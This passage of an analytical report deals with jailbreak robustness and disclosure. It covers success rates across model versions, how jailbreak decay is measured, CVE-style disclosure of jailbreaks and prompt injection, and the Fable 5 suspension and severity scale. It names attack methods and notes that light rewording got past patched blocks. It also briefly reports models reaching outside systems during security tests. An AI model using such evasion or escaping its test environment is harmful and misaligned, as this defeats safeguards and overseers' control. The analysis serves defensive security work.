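| PAP, answered attempts only | 3.1% | 0.7% | 9.5% |

Fable 5.1, the newest of the three, was the least robust on this measure, so a developer who had tested Fable 5 would have been wrong to assume that its successor was at least as safe. Older, fixed tricks had almost stopped working on the two earlier models. Franco also made about 47,000 attempts with well-known templates against each of them, and 0.17% succeeded on Opus 4.8 and 0.04% on Fable 5. Franco did not try these templates on Fable 5.1.

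Much of Fable 5's advantage under TAP came from returning no response to 44% of attempts. When it did respond, it did about as badly as Opus 4.8. That comparison matters to someone studying the model's own training, but for a customer an empty response is still a failed attack, so the unadjusted rates describe the product better.

How much worse Fable 5.1 is remains uncertain, because Franco tested it some months after the others and used a newer model to write the attack prompts. Franco argues that a stronger attacker would have raised the rates for both methods about equally, but most of the gap is in PAP. That argument is not very strong, because a better writer might well help PAP more. PAP depends entirely on one piece of writing, while TAP can make up for poor writing by trying again. Franco also gives the gap for answered TAP attempts as zero in the limitations, but reports 9.7% and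 12.1% in the results. Running the newer attacker against Fable 5 would settle the question, but Franco has not done so.

The ranking also depends somewhat on how many judges must vote that an attack succeeded. If one or two votes are enough, Opus 4.8 becomes the least robust model, slightly less robust than Fable 5.1. Fable 5 is the most robust under every voting rule.

### Attackers change too

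The attacks people use also change, which can weaken a defence even if it stays the same. In *JailbreaksOverTime*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) built a timeline of 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless requests from February to December 2023. They trained a detector, a separate model that flags jailbreaks, on the first month of data and left it unchanged. The share of jailbreaks it missed rose from 0.2% to 5.5% over the next nine months.

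This experiment measures how well an old defence works against new attacks, not how long old attacks last. The timeline is also partly artificial. About 3,000 of the jailbreaks come from only 76 templates, which the researchers sampled according to how many votes each had on a jailbreak-sharing website at the time. Votes are a reasonable guide to popularity, but a prompt can lose popularity because it stopped working or because people found one they preferred. A provider therefore can't conclude that it has fixed a flaw just because the attack has disappeared from its logs.

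### How to measure decay

To measure how quickly attacks stop working, a tester should choose a fixed set of attacks at the start and keep rerunning it. Replacing failed attacks with newer ones would hide the decay. The tester should also confirm each attack with fresh attempts before measurement begins. Otherwise, attacks included because of one lucky success would seem to decay at the first rerun.

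Each rerun needs enough attempts to make false alarms unlikely. Suppose an input's success rate stays at 30%, and a tester tries it ten times every month and concludes that it has stopped working if all ten attempts fail. The chance of a false alarm is about 3% each month, but 29% over a year. With 20 attempts a month, the chance over a year is about 1%.

Two controls help explain why an attack's success rate has fallen. The first is to send the same requests without the attack on every test date. If the success rate falls from 40% to 25% with the attack and from 20% to 5% without it, the attack still adds 20 points, and the model has probably become more cautious in general. The second is to run the attacks on an open model that the tester keeps unchanged on their own machine. If the attacks start failing there too, the tester's code or judge has probably changed.

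It is also hard to measure how long an attack lasts when the provider retires the model it targets. Suppose a tester reruns 20 attacks every month, each on a particular model snapshot, and after the first rerun the provider retires the snapshots for six attacks that still worked. Nobody knows how long those six would have lasted. Statisticians call such cases censored, and medical researchers have the same problem when patients leave a trial.

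The usual solution is the Kaplan–Meier estimate. At each test date $i$, let $n_i$ be the number of attacks that the tester can still follow and that had worked until then, and let $d_i$ be the number that have now stopped. The estimated share that survives to time $t$ is

$$\hat{S}(t) = \prod_{i:\,t_i \le t}\left(1-\frac{d_i}{n_i}\right).$$

| Month | Attacks tested | Stopped working | Lost to retirement afterwards | Estimated survival |
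|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 4 | 6 | 80% |
| 2 | 10 | 2 | 0 | 80% × 8/10 = 64% |
| 3 | 8 | 2 | 0 | 64% × 6/8 = 48% |

The estimated median lifetime is three months, since that is when survival first drops below half. Survival after three months would be 30% if the six retired cases were counted as having stopped working, and 60% if they were counted as still working. Excluding them would give 43%, but would ignore that they survived the first month.

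The method assumes that a model's retirement is unrelated to how long an attack would have kept working, which may be false if providers retire their most vulnerable models first. A tester interested in a product rather than a single snapshot should switch to the successor when the provider replaces the model. Most retirements then no longer count as censored cases.

Attacks of the same type often fail together, so counting each attack separately can overstate the evidence. If one safeguard blocked most of the 39 failed GPT-3.5 prompts, they are closer to one observation of how long an attack lasts than to 39. A survival curve also treats every failure as permanent, but an old attack can start working again after a later release. Testers should publish the success rate for each date along with the curve, and keep testing attacks that have failed.

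### How fast providers patch

Fast patching limits how long an attacker can use each jailbreak. Suppose a jailbreak lasts $L$ days once an attacker starts using it, and the attacker then needs $S$ days to find another. In the long run, the attacker has a working jailbreak for a fraction $L/(L+S)$ of the time. If the search takes five days, this fraction is 17% when the provider patches after one day and 86% when it patches after a month.

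*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) assumes two patching times. Its hypothetical developer updates its models every 24 hours to resist newly discovered jailbreaks, and can bring a rising risk back under control within a month. Clymer and colleagues call the month an arbitrary stand-in for whatever a real developer can conservatively promise.

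They also propose a way to test patching. Testers who work through a prepared list of harmful requests can exploit a jailbreak much faster than a real attacker, who spends most of the time on other parts of the plan. The developer would therefore patch every 24 hours or once the testers have received as many answers as a real attacker could use in a day, whichever comes first. If jailbreaks are rare, the developer can edit each one into several variations and give them to different testers to get more trials of the patch.

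The snapshot studies can't replace such a test because they show only that OpenAI added its safeguard against the 2023 prompts sometime between June and November, not when it first learned of the prompts or how long it worked on the fix.

Piet and colleagues' results suggest that a separate detector can adapt faster than the model it protects. They point out that retraining a leading model is slow and expensive, so its safety training often lags months behind the newest attacks. When they retrained their detector every week on its own past verdicts, it missed 0.3% of jailbreaks over the whole period, compared with about 4% without retraining. Both versions wrongly flagged 0.1% of harmless requests. They warn that this works only while attacks change gradually, because the detector can't learn from a completely new type of attack that it fails to recognise.

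A useful record of a fix would include the dates when the provider received the report, when the exact prompt stopped working, and when reworded versions stopped working. In the GPT-3.5 case, the exact prompts stopped working well before their reworded versions did, so a provider that closed the report as soon as the exact prompts failed would have recorded a fix too early.

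## Whether jailbreaks should be disclosed like software vulnerabilities

Software companies record publicly known flaws in the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) list, which has given each one an identifier since 1999. A typical entry names the versions that have the flaw and those that fix it. Some researchers want developers to handle jailbreaks similarly, but OpenAI keeps jailbreaks out of its CVE process, and others have designed separate schemes for AI flaws.

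### How a software flaw gets its identifier

The usual practice is coordinated disclosure, in which the finder tells the vendor privately and publishes after a fix or an agreed period. A flaw in GitLab, a platform where programmers store and discuss code, is a good example because it involves a language model. Prompt injection allowed an attacker to read private issues, which are discussion threads about bugs and tasks. CIRCL, Luxembourg's computer incident response centre, provides the full record on its page *Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting*.

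1. A researcher who goes by joaxcar reported the flaw privately through HackerOne, a company that runs bug bounties.
2. The vendor tries to reproduce a reported flaw and decides whether it is a vulnerability. The definition in the CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026) covers weaknesses that someone can exploit to damage confidentiality, integrity or availability. It also mentions conditions that allow a violation of a security policy.
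3. A CVE Numbering Authority (CNA), an organisation with permission to assign identifiers, reserves one. Many vendors are CNAs for their own products. GitLab reserved CVE-2024-3303 on 4 April 2024, so both sides could use that name long before the public knew of the flaw.
4. The vendor works out which versions have the flaw and releases fixed ones. CVE-2024-3303 affects GitLab from version 16.0 up to 17.6.5, from 17.7 up to 17.7.4 and from 17.8 up to 17.8.2. The version at the end of each range contains the fix.
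5. The CNA picks a weakness class from a separate list, the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE). This flaw belongs to CWE-1427, for products that build prompts in a way that leaves the model unable to tell a user's text from the developer's instructions.
6. The CNA publishes the record. GitLab did so on 13 February 2025, 315 days after reserving the identifier, and credited joaxcar.

An administrator can tell from this record, without trying the attack, that GitLab 17.7.3 needs the update and 17.7.4 doesn't. The record doesn't include a success rate or name the language model, but administrators don't need either because the fix came in GitLab's own software, which has version numbers.

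Some records are inconsistent or incomplete. A Salesforce record on the same page describes a flaw in versions before 1.12.1, but one of its machine-readable fields gives the limit as 1.11.6. A record for the coding tool Windsurf lists an affected version and the model it used, but no fixed version.

By November 2026, CIRCL's *Common Weakness Enumeration* listed 29 records that cited CWE-1427. In one of the newest, logged-in users could make a chat assistant reveal its hidden system prompt. That is close to a jailbreak, but it exposed confidential information and affected a product with version numbers.

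### The case for treating jailbreaks the same way

Even a shared name for each jailbreak would help. At a forum that the CVE Program (2026) held in July, the security researcher Jerry Gamblin described CVE as a solution to a naming problem. Jailbreaks have that problem too, because two people who report the same jailbreak to different companies will probably describe it differently, which makes it hard to tell whether both companies have fixed the same thing.

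Jailbreak reports that list the range of affected model versions would help businesses that build on a particular snapshot. For example, when OpenAI's November 2023 snapshot of GPT-3.5 resisted old jailbreak prompts, a public record could have warned customers who still used the March snapshot.

The other two attractions of software-style disclosure are credit and deadlines, which current arrangements for jailbreaks handle poorly. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) describe the older norm in software as an embargo of a few months, after which the finder may publish. Anthropic and OpenAI instead run bounties for jailbreaks related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons under non-disclosure agreements. Anthropic's terms forbid participants from revealing even resolved jailbreaks without its consent, and OpenAI's terms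 cover all prompts, outputs and findings.

Outside such programmes, a reporter may get no response. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed xAI a jailbreak that worked across many kinds of harmful request, with screenshots of the results, and received only an automated reply. Both writers have a stake in better terms for outside testers, since Barton-Cooper reports jailbreaks and Gleave runs FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for developers. But the contract terms they quote are damaging even without their commentary.

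One of Anthropic's reporting channels suggests that looser terms can be acceptable to a developer. It accepts reports from anyone about jailbreaks that get Claude Fable 5 to help with cyberattacks. Reporters sign no non-disclosure agreement, may publish once they have agreed on the timing with Anthropic, and may tell other affected vendors. Barton-Cooper and Gleave would like the same arrangement for biological and chemical weapons. However, Anthropic pays nothing for the cyberattack reports and opened the channel only recently, so it is too early to know how many people will use it.

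Keeping a flaw quiet clearly harms customers who run their own copy of the software. The security researcher Aonan Guan found that prompt injection could make AI tools from Anthropic, Google and GitHub leak passwords and access keys. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties, then kept quiet*, all three companies paid Guan, but none published an advisory or assigned a CVE identifier. Customers who had locked their tool to an older version therefore had no warning, and automated scanners had nothing to look for. GitHub at first replied that it "could not reproduce" the flaw. The vendors failed to use CVE practice, which already covers this kind of case well.

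### Two public notes about jailbreaks

CERT/CC, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University, has helped vulnerability finders and vendors coordinate disclosures since 1988. In 2025 it tried its usual format on jailbreaks twice. *ChatGPT-4o contains security bypass vulnerability through time and search functions* (VU#733789) appeared in January, and *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (VU#667211) followed in April.

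| | January note | April note |
|---|---|---|
| Services | ChatGPT-4o | Eight for one jailbreak, seven for the other |
| Dated model snapshot | None | None |
| Number of attempts or success rate | None | None |
| Entry for vendor statements | Empty | One statement from seven vendors |
| Fix | OpenAI "has mitigated" it, no date | Vendors "have altered services", no names or dates |
| From first notice to publication | 45 days | 50 days |

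CERT/CC itself repeated the jailbreak for the January note, which many recipients of a report don't do. It describes the result as "several times in a row" without giving the number, which affects what can be concluded about the success rate. Four successes in four attempts would rule out true success rates below about 47% with 95% confidence, and eight in eight would rule out rates below about 69%. CERT/CC also reports that some variants were more successful than others, again without counts.

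In these tests, ChatGPT removed the prompt for violating its usage policy but still answered it. Anyone repeating the tests needs to know this, because if they stopped at the removal notice, they would record a failed attempt.

The vendor entries are even less informative than the descriptions. The January note gives OpenAI's status as "unknown" and includes no statement from it, although the note itself quotes an OpenAI spokesperson. In April, CERT/CC had no statement to print from six of the seven vendors. Microsoft's Copilot was listed as an affected service, but Microsoft had no vendor entry.

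The text lists the seventh vendor, DeepSeek, as affected by both jailbreaks, but the vendor entries list it as "Not Affected" by one of them. DeepSeek's statement explains the contradiction. The company did not deny that the jailbreak worked, but argued that it was a traditional jailbreak rather than a vulnerability in the system's architecture, and that supposed internal details in the reporter's example were hallucinations. The status field has no option for a jailbreak that works but that the vendor doesn't consider a vulnerability.

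CERT/CC's note is also available in a separate machine-readable format, which allows only the statuses "known affected" and "known not affected". The file has one product entry, "DeepSeek Products", listed as not affected. A company that scanned the file to check its chatbot would find no affected products.

The notes were still useful because they gave each case a stable number, credited the reporters and alerted several vendors at about the same time. But readers can't tell from them which version was vulnerable, how often the attack worked or when it stopped working.

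### Why "affected" and "fixed" fit poorly

OpenAI is a CNA and could assign identifiers to its own jailbreaks, but its November 2025 policy excludes jailbreaks, hallucinations and other problems of model behaviour, and asks people to report them through separate safety channels (OpenAI, 2025). OpenAI also generally doesn't reserve identifiers for flaws on its own servers, so a jailbreak of ChatGPT would probably get no identifier even if OpenAI dropped the exclusion.

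The server-side rule makes some sense. Customers learn from CVE records that they need to update, but people who use ChatGPT have nothing to update, since OpenAI changes the service for everyone. This reasoning is weaker for developers who choose a dated snapshot, because they can stay on a vulnerable one for months.

The CVE Program's rules partly support excluding jailbreaks. Under them, getting past an "inherently imperfect" detection technique should not normally count as a vulnerability, with exceptions such as techniques that are fundamentally ineffective and specific flaws in how a vendor built them. A classifier that blocks most harmful requests looks a lot like imperfect detection. However, the definition of a vulnerability includes violations of a security policy, and a jailbreak violates a policy of some kind. Whether a ban on weapons advice is a *security* policy is a matter of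 interpretation. A working group that advises the CVE Board has drafted guidance on AI products and emphasised that most issues arise in applications of models rather than in the models themselves.

If the CVE Program decided to accept jailbreaks, someone would still have to list the affected versions. Every copy of GitLab 17.7.3 contains the same faulty code, so one careful test is enough to establish that the version is affected. A jailbreak has a success rate on each model snapshot, so calling a snapshot "affected" requires a cut-off. Those who accept a single success would mark a snapshot as affected if the jailbreak worked once in 200 attempts. Under a threshold like the 50% in OpenAI's safety bounty, the same snapshot would be unaffected.

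Chance can also create false gaps in the range of versions listed as affected. If an input works 20% of the time on each of five snapshots, and a vendor tries it ten times on each, there is a 43% chance that at least one snapshot shows no successes. The record would then list that snapshot as safe, and customers might switch to it without reducing their risk.

"Fixed" is also hard to apply to a jailbreak. Suppose an update cuts a jailbreak's success rate from 30% to 1%. The vendor will want to call this real improvement a fix, but an attacker who can retry a hundred times will still succeed more often than not. Labeling the jailbreak either "fixed" or "not fixed" would mislead someone, so it is more accurate to report the success rate with its date and number of attempts.

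A range such as "all versions before 17.7.4" is also accurate only if later versions keep the fix. Software vendors sometimes reintroduce old bugs, but there is less reason to expect a fix to last in models, because each new model goes through its own training. Newer models are also not necessarily safer. In Franco's tests, Claude Fable 5.1 was easier to jailbreak than Fable 5.

Finally, outsiders can't check a claimed fix to a hosted service the way they can check a fix to GitLab. Anyone who still has GitLab 17.7.3 can install it beside 17.7.4 and try the attack on both. People outside OpenAI can't run ChatGPT as it was in January 2025, with the same system prompt and filters, so they can't check what "mitigated" meant.

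Publishing a jailbreak also benefits different people than publishing a software vulnerability does. A GitLab customer is a potential victim of the flaw and can protect themselves once they know about it. With a jailbreak, the user is the attacker, and the potential victims are usually people who have no control over the chatbot. A public deadline still puts pressure on the developer, but if it passes without a fix, publication helps attackers more than it helps the public. Prompt injection is more like an ordinary software vulnerability in this respect, because the user is the victim.

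### What other vendors accept

OpenAI's exclusion is typical. Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, studied the disclosure policies of 264 AI vendors. Of these vendors, 36% had no public channel for reporting flaws, and only 48 (18%) mentioned AI-specific flaws. The table shows how often those policies accepted or excluded certain types of flaw.

| Type of flaw | Accepted | Excluded |
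|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to data | 9 | 0 |
| Failures of authorisation | 8 | 0 |
| Copying a model through its answers | 9 | 1 |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
| Jailbreaks | 3 | 8 |
| Hallucination | 1 | 6 |

Though the counts are small, it is clear enough that vendors accept flaws that break a familiar security goal, regardless of the model's role, and mostly exclude flaws that consist only of model output.

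Their reasons vary. Eight vendors wanted a demonstrable impact, and seven regarded the behaviour as expected. Five cited poor reproducibility. Meta, for example, excluded problems that "cannot consistently be reproduced". Two said they could not patch the flaw directly. Google said that jailbreaks affect only the user's own session and that a complete fix may be infeasible.

The argument that a jailbreak affects only the user's own session holds for a rude answer, but not for instructions that the user then uses against someone else. Poor reproducibility is a better reason to ask reporters for a success rate than to refuse their reports. Some vendors seem to agree. Piao and colleagues found four that make exceptions for otherwise excluded flaws if the report is reproducible or includes a strong demonstration.

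The study covers policies up to August 2025. A year later, Barton-Cooper and Gleave found that OpenAI and Anthropic were the only leading developers with a concrete route for reporting jailbreaks. Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) excluded jailbreaks from their disclosure programmes. Google argues that such problems need long-term, multidisciplinary work and prefers to receive reports through the feedback buttons in its products. Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried the buttons and got no acknowledgement. They also dispute that fixes must take so long, because some methods let a defender block a whole class of jailbreaks from a few examples.

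Vendors may also worry about having to sort through bad reports. At the CVE Program's forum, people who process vulnerability reports complained of duplicates, false positives and long AI-generated submissions. Jailbreak reports would be even harder to sort, because a checker may need dozens of attempts to find out that a report is false.

### Schemes designed for AI flaws

If CVE's fields don't fit, a disclosure scheme could start from the fact that models make mistakes. Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee (2024), in *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI*, use the example of a spam filter. Everyone expects the filter to miss some emails, so a report of one miss is of little use, but a report of an easy way to get any email past it is valuable. Some outputs, however, are so unacceptable that even one is an issue.

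The proposal measures a model against its developer's own promises. The developer publishes an extended model card that states what the system is for and what its known limits are, with numbers if possible. In one example, a developer promises that its malware detector will miss no more than 10% of malicious files. A single missed file is consistent with that promise, but 30 misses in a fair sample of 100 malicious files would show a flaw.

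A report then goes through three stages:

1. The vendor checks that the submitted inputs and outputs support the description.
2. The vendor decides whether the behaviour violates the card. It may ask for more data or reject the report on statistical grounds.
3. A reporter whose report the vendor rejects can appeal to an independent panel, which may look at confidential data from the vendor.

After accepting a report, the vendor keeps the examples and reruns them periodically, because a flaw that disappears in one version may return in a later one.

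This solves much of the problem with the word "affected". If a developer promised that a harmful request would succeed in at most one attempt in a thousand, the hypothetical report of three successes in ten would be hard to dismiss, because the odds of that happening by chance would be about 1 in 8 million. The promise would have to state that it covers hostile inputs, because a developer could truthfully claim one failure in a thousand ordinary conversations even if a carefully chosen jailbreak worked nearly every time. Developers also write their own cards, and it is hard to show that a model violates a vague one. Cattell and colleagues note that the card for one Mistral model was too sparse for their process.

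Their report template calls for at least one sample input and the output it produced, but not for the number of attempts the reporter made. Three harmful outputs could come from three attempts or from 3,000. The vendor may reject a report because its samples are unrepresentative, and it needs the total number of attempts to judge whether they are.

Longpre and colleagues report a trial at the hacker conference DEF CON 32 in which participants received model cards, prepared statistical reports and took disputes to an independent panel. This suggests that the process can work at an organised event, but a commercial vendor has more reason to resist a panel's verdict.

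Longpre and colleagues concentrate on an earlier step, getting a report to the right people with enough information in it. For FLARE-AI, they compared 12 reporting systems and consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and CERT/CC. The length of the forms varied a great deal:

| Form | Required fields | Total fields |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, through Bugcrowd | 4 | 7 |
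| Anthropic, through HackerOne | 5 | 9–20 |
| Google, AI bounty | 8–9 | 10–12 |
| CISA, the US cybersecurity agency | 18–20 | 28–45 |
| MITRE ATLAS, a database of attacks on AI | 15 | 53 |
| FLARE-AI | 6 | 17–30 |

Developers told the researchers that they need to know the model's version as well as its name, how the reporter accessed it, and the reporter's location. Most forms either omit these details or leave them to a free-text box. The experts who file reports wanted short forms, while those who receive them wanted more detail. FLARE-AI is meant to satisfy both groups. It starts with questions about whether harm has already occurred and whether someone could misuse the flaw, then shows only the questions that apply.

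The form is better for routing reports than for reproducing the flaws they describe. Its optional fields include reproduction steps and "statistical validation metrics", which the paper doesn't define. Neither the paper's list of fields nor its sample report has a place for the number of attempts, the number of successes, the temperature or the effort level. The sample report gives the version as "GPT-3.5-Turbo", an undated name that covered several snapshots, and describes the flaw's prevalence as "uncommon". A reporter could put better information in the free text, but automated sorting software would have trouble finding it there.

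The most helpful optional field may be the session identifier, which lets the provider look up the original conversation in its logs and could help it recover many of the settings that the reporter never saw. But FLARE-AI's main innovation is to send one report to several organisations, and the others can't see that provider's logs, so they depend on what the reporter wrote down.

Longpre and colleagues tested early versions of the form with security researchers who used it to report real flaws, and fixed the problems that came up. They have not yet measured whether the form leads to more reports or faster fixes.

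### How much of an attack to publish

A report that anyone can reproduce is also a report that anyone can misuse. The MLCommons benchmark of October 2026 leans heavily towards caution. Maple and colleagues tested eight open models with 264 harmful requests, first unchanged and then rewritten with known attacks. The share of unsafe responses rose from 11.1% to 18.7%. They divide the evidence behind these figures as follows:

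| Published | For authorised reviewers only |
|---|---|
| An overall grade for each model, and its loss of safety under attack | Each model's results by type of harm or attack |
| Results by type of harm and of attack, averaged over the models | Names of the specific attacks, rewritten prompts and code |
| The scoring rules and the judge's measured error rates | The judge's component models, prompts and thresholds |

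They withheld the attacks because criminals could use them and because developers could train their models on the exact test prompts, which would raise the scores without making the models more robust. Because publication is irreversible, they judged each item by the worst harm it could realistically cause, not the typical harm. They applied this most strictly to weapons of mass destruction, where attackers often lack the specialist knowledge they need.

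Because the attacks are not public, outsiders can't repeat the test. They could download the same weights, since all eight models are open, but they would not know which attacks to run. Even a description might not be enough, since the attacks that Fang and colleagues rebuilt from papers alone did noticeably worse than those they rebuilt with the original code. Reviewers whom MLCommons trusts can see everything, but so far only one member organisation has examined the attack implementations, so confidence in the benchmark depends on very few people outside the team. JailbreakBench, an older benchmark, instead requires researchers to release their attacks.

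Maple and colleagues also withhold some results because the results are too uncertain. Child-safety experts advised them that organisations fighting child sexual exploitation would find each model's scores on it useful. The researchers decided to publish these scores only with margins of error, and the current judge is not good enough to support such margins. This condition is sensible, and adopting it would improve many jailbreak papers.

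Software disclosure also allows some details to stay private. The public GitLab record links to the technical details of the attack, but only people with permission can open them. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want a similar compromise for jailbreaks. They accept that full prompts and harmful outputs should stay confidential, but want researchers to be free to describe their work in general terms after a fix or an agreed period. They also want exceptions that let researchers inform governments and other affected developers.

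Publishing a jailbreak after a fix is riskier than publishing a software flaw after a fix, however. If someone publishes the GitLab attack, it fails against everyone who has updated. But light rewording got past OpenAI's blocks on the GPT-3.5 prompts of 2023, so an attacker who had the old text needed only small changes to make it work again. With open models, there is no "after a fix", because developers can't update the copies that people have downloaded.

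A tester who withholds a prompt can still publish its hash. Anyone who later receives the prompt in confidence can confirm that it is the one in the report, though this doesn't help people who never receive it.

### When several vendors share a flaw

The jailbreaks in CERT/CC's April note worked with almost the same wording on services from up to eight companies. Someone who finds such a jailbreak must either contact each company or rely on someone else to pass the report on. Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that AI developers share reports with competitors. Non-disclosure agreements make this worse, because it is unclear whether someone who submits a jailbreak to one company's bounty program may warn the others.

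Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose an independent clearinghouse. It would accept reports all year, grade them by a common standard, notify all affected developers and relevant governments at once, and set an embargo. After the embargo, it would help the finder publish and would release statistics on how long each developer took. Two parts of this already exist. Members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, share information about jailbreaks under an agreement, and FLARE-AI can send reports to CERT/CC.

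An embargo is harder to choose when more companies are involved. If each of seven vendors independently has an 80% chance of fixing a flaw within 45 days, the chance that all seven have done so is 21%. The coordinator must then either publish while some services are still vulnerable or let the slowest vendor set the date. In the April case, X had 17 days between notification and publication, while most of the others had 50. Wider sharing also gives more people the chance to leak the attack. CERT/CC handles the same problems in software by negotiation.

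When companies disclose flaws separately, a common cause can go unnoticed. In 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta each disclosed that models had reached outside systems during security tests. According to eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Meta AI Breaches Shared the Same Testing Vendor*, CNBC then linked all three incidents to one testing company, Irregular, whose test environments reportedly had configuration weaknesses. The incidents involved flaws in the broad sense, though not jailbreaks, and a shared register might have exposed the connection sooner.

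Even when companies openly disclose the same problem, their figures may not be comparable. *Study Finds Four Major AI Labs Use Incompatible Prompt Injection Metrics* reports that VentureBeat compared what Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta published about prompt injection in 2026 and found that no two used the same metrics. Anthropic reported that attackers hijacked its browser agent in 31% of test scenarios before safeguards took effect, while the other companies tested different attacks under different conditions and defined success differently. Customers therefore can't use these documents to rank the four products.

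## How severity is rated when a report is disputed

A developer and a reporter can agree that a jailbreak works but disagree about how severe it is. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, even established testing organisations find that developers listen to them but contest the severity of their findings and decide alone when to update safeguards. In June 2026, a dispute over severity between Anthropic and the US government took a leading model off the market for nearly three weeks.

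### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 share an underlying model. Anthropic offered Fable 5 to the general public with strong safeguards, and offered Mythos 5 with fewer safeguards to a few partners for defensive security work.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases both models |
| By 12 June | US officials learn that Amazon researchers have got past Fable 5's safeguards |
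| 12 June | The Commerce Department bars foreign nationals from using the models, and Anthropic suspends them for everyone |
| 26 June | The government approves Mythos 5 for some US organisations |
| 30 June | The government lifts the export controls |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returns with a new classifier |

The order applied to foreign nationals inside and outside the United States. According to *Anthropic Suspends Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Access* (2026), it even covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it had to shut out all users. The law firm Greenberg Traurig called the order an escalation in the use of export controls in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*.

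The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, collected statements from Anthropic and the administration in *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026) while the model was still offline. Anthropic described "a potential narrow, non-universal jailbreak" for which it had only "verbal evidence". The administration replied that the report came from a "highly credible trusted partner". They could both be right, because Anthropic was talking about what the jailbreak could do and the administration about who had found it. A trustworthy partner can correctly report that an input worked and still overrate the danger.

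The accounts of what led to the order also differ. CNAS writes that researchers at Amazon and several other companies had jailbroken the model, and that the Commerce Department acted when Anthropic did not immediately fix the flaw and disable access. Anthropic's timeline names only Amazon and includes no earlier request to disable the model.

### What Anthropic's tests showed

Amazon's researchers had prompted Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities. In one case, the model also wrote code demonstrating how to exploit the vulnerability. Over the next two weeks, Anthropic reviewed the evidence with Amazon and the government and tried the same tasks on other models. Anthropic reports that many weaker models, including Kimi K2.7, GPT-5.5 and its own Claude Opus 4.8, could also find these vulnerabilities, and that every model it tried, even Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the demonstration.

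This is good evidence that the outputs in Amazon's report were not unique to Fable 5. It is weaker evidence about how much Fable 5 would help an attacker, because "could" only means that a model succeeded at least once in an unstated number of attempts. Suppose Fable 5 finds a certain kind of vulnerability on half of its attempts and a weaker model on one attempt in twenty. Both can find it, but someone who scans 100 vulnerable programs once each will find about 50 vulnerabilities with Fable 5 and about 5 with the weaker model. Anthropic's testers also knew which vulnerabilities to look for, and the company doesn't say how much of that knowledge went into the prompts.

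Anthropic then trained a classifier that blocks Amazon's technique "in over 99% of cases". *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) repeats this figure for security professionals. Anthropic doesn't give the number of attempts. Showing with 95% confidence that the true rate is at least 99% would take at least 299 attempts, even if all were blocked. An attacker who keeps retrying may still get through, although Anthropic says the resulting output isn't detailed enough to help with an attack.

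*Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?*, from the security newsletter Resilient Cyber, states that CAISI, the government's AI testing centre, verified the 99% figure. Anthropic reports only that CAISI's researchers tested the old and new safeguards and agree that both are extremely strong, which doesn't confirm any particular rate.

When the new classifier blocks a request, Anthropic's software notifies the user and sends the request to Claude Opus 4.8, one of the models that could find the same vulnerabilities. Someone who repeats Amazon's input today might therefore get much the same answer from a different model. Blocking the answer on Fable 5 alone achieved little if the answer is dangerous. If it is harmless, as Anthropic argues, the classifier mostly inconveniences programmers, because it also flags more of their innocent coding and debugging requests.

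The government's closing statement left open whether officials still thought the original jailbreak had been serious. Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* quotes Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick as saying that officials had worked with Anthropic "to analyze and approve Fable 5".

### Anthropic's severity scale

Anthropic concluded that developers and governments lacked a shared way to describe how severe a jailbreak is. In early July, it published a draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, which it is developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The scale covers only jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks. Its levels are CJS-0 (informational), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) and CJS-4 (critical), and each is meant to be several times as serious as the one below.

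A grader scores the jailbreak on four axes:

| Axis | Scores low if | Scores high if |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Widely available tools can already do the same | The output is at expert level or greatly speeds up experts |
| Breadth | The technique works on a single vulnerability | It works on many targets or types of attack |
| Ease of weaponisation | It takes skilled prompting and many retries | One prompt works on the first or second try |
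| Discoverability | It takes months of specialist work to find, or a trusted reporter keeps it secret | It is public or very easy to find |

If the capability gain is 0, the scoring stops and the jailbreak is CJS-0. Otherwise the grader adds the four scores, and the sum determines a provisional level. The grader may raise this level but never lower it. Anthropic gives three reasons for raising it: the output is dangerous enough by itself to justify a higher level, the flaw will take a long time to fix, or combining the jailbreak with other unfixed ones makes the total risk much worse.

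*Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) gives examples from both ends of the severity scale. A publicly shared prompt that disables a model's safety behaviour across many offensive tasks is rated CJS-4. A harmless demonstration of a common database attack, of the kind found in tutorials, is rated CJS-0.

Adding the scores makes sense if each is roughly a logarithm, and Anthropic does call the scale logarithmic in spirit. Suppose that each point on an axis multiplies the risk by some factor $c$. With scores $g$, $b$, $e$ and $d$ on the four axes, the total risk is then proportional to

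$$c^{g}\times c^{b}\times c^{e}\times c^{d}=c^{\,g+b+e+d}.$$

This is also why capability gain needs a stopping rule. A score of 0 multiplies the risk by $c^0 = 1$, so without the rule a jailbreak that gave attackers nothing new could still reach a high level by being public and easy to use. The sum also gives a point for being easy to find the same weight as a point of capability gain, and Anthropic offers no evidence that they matter equally.

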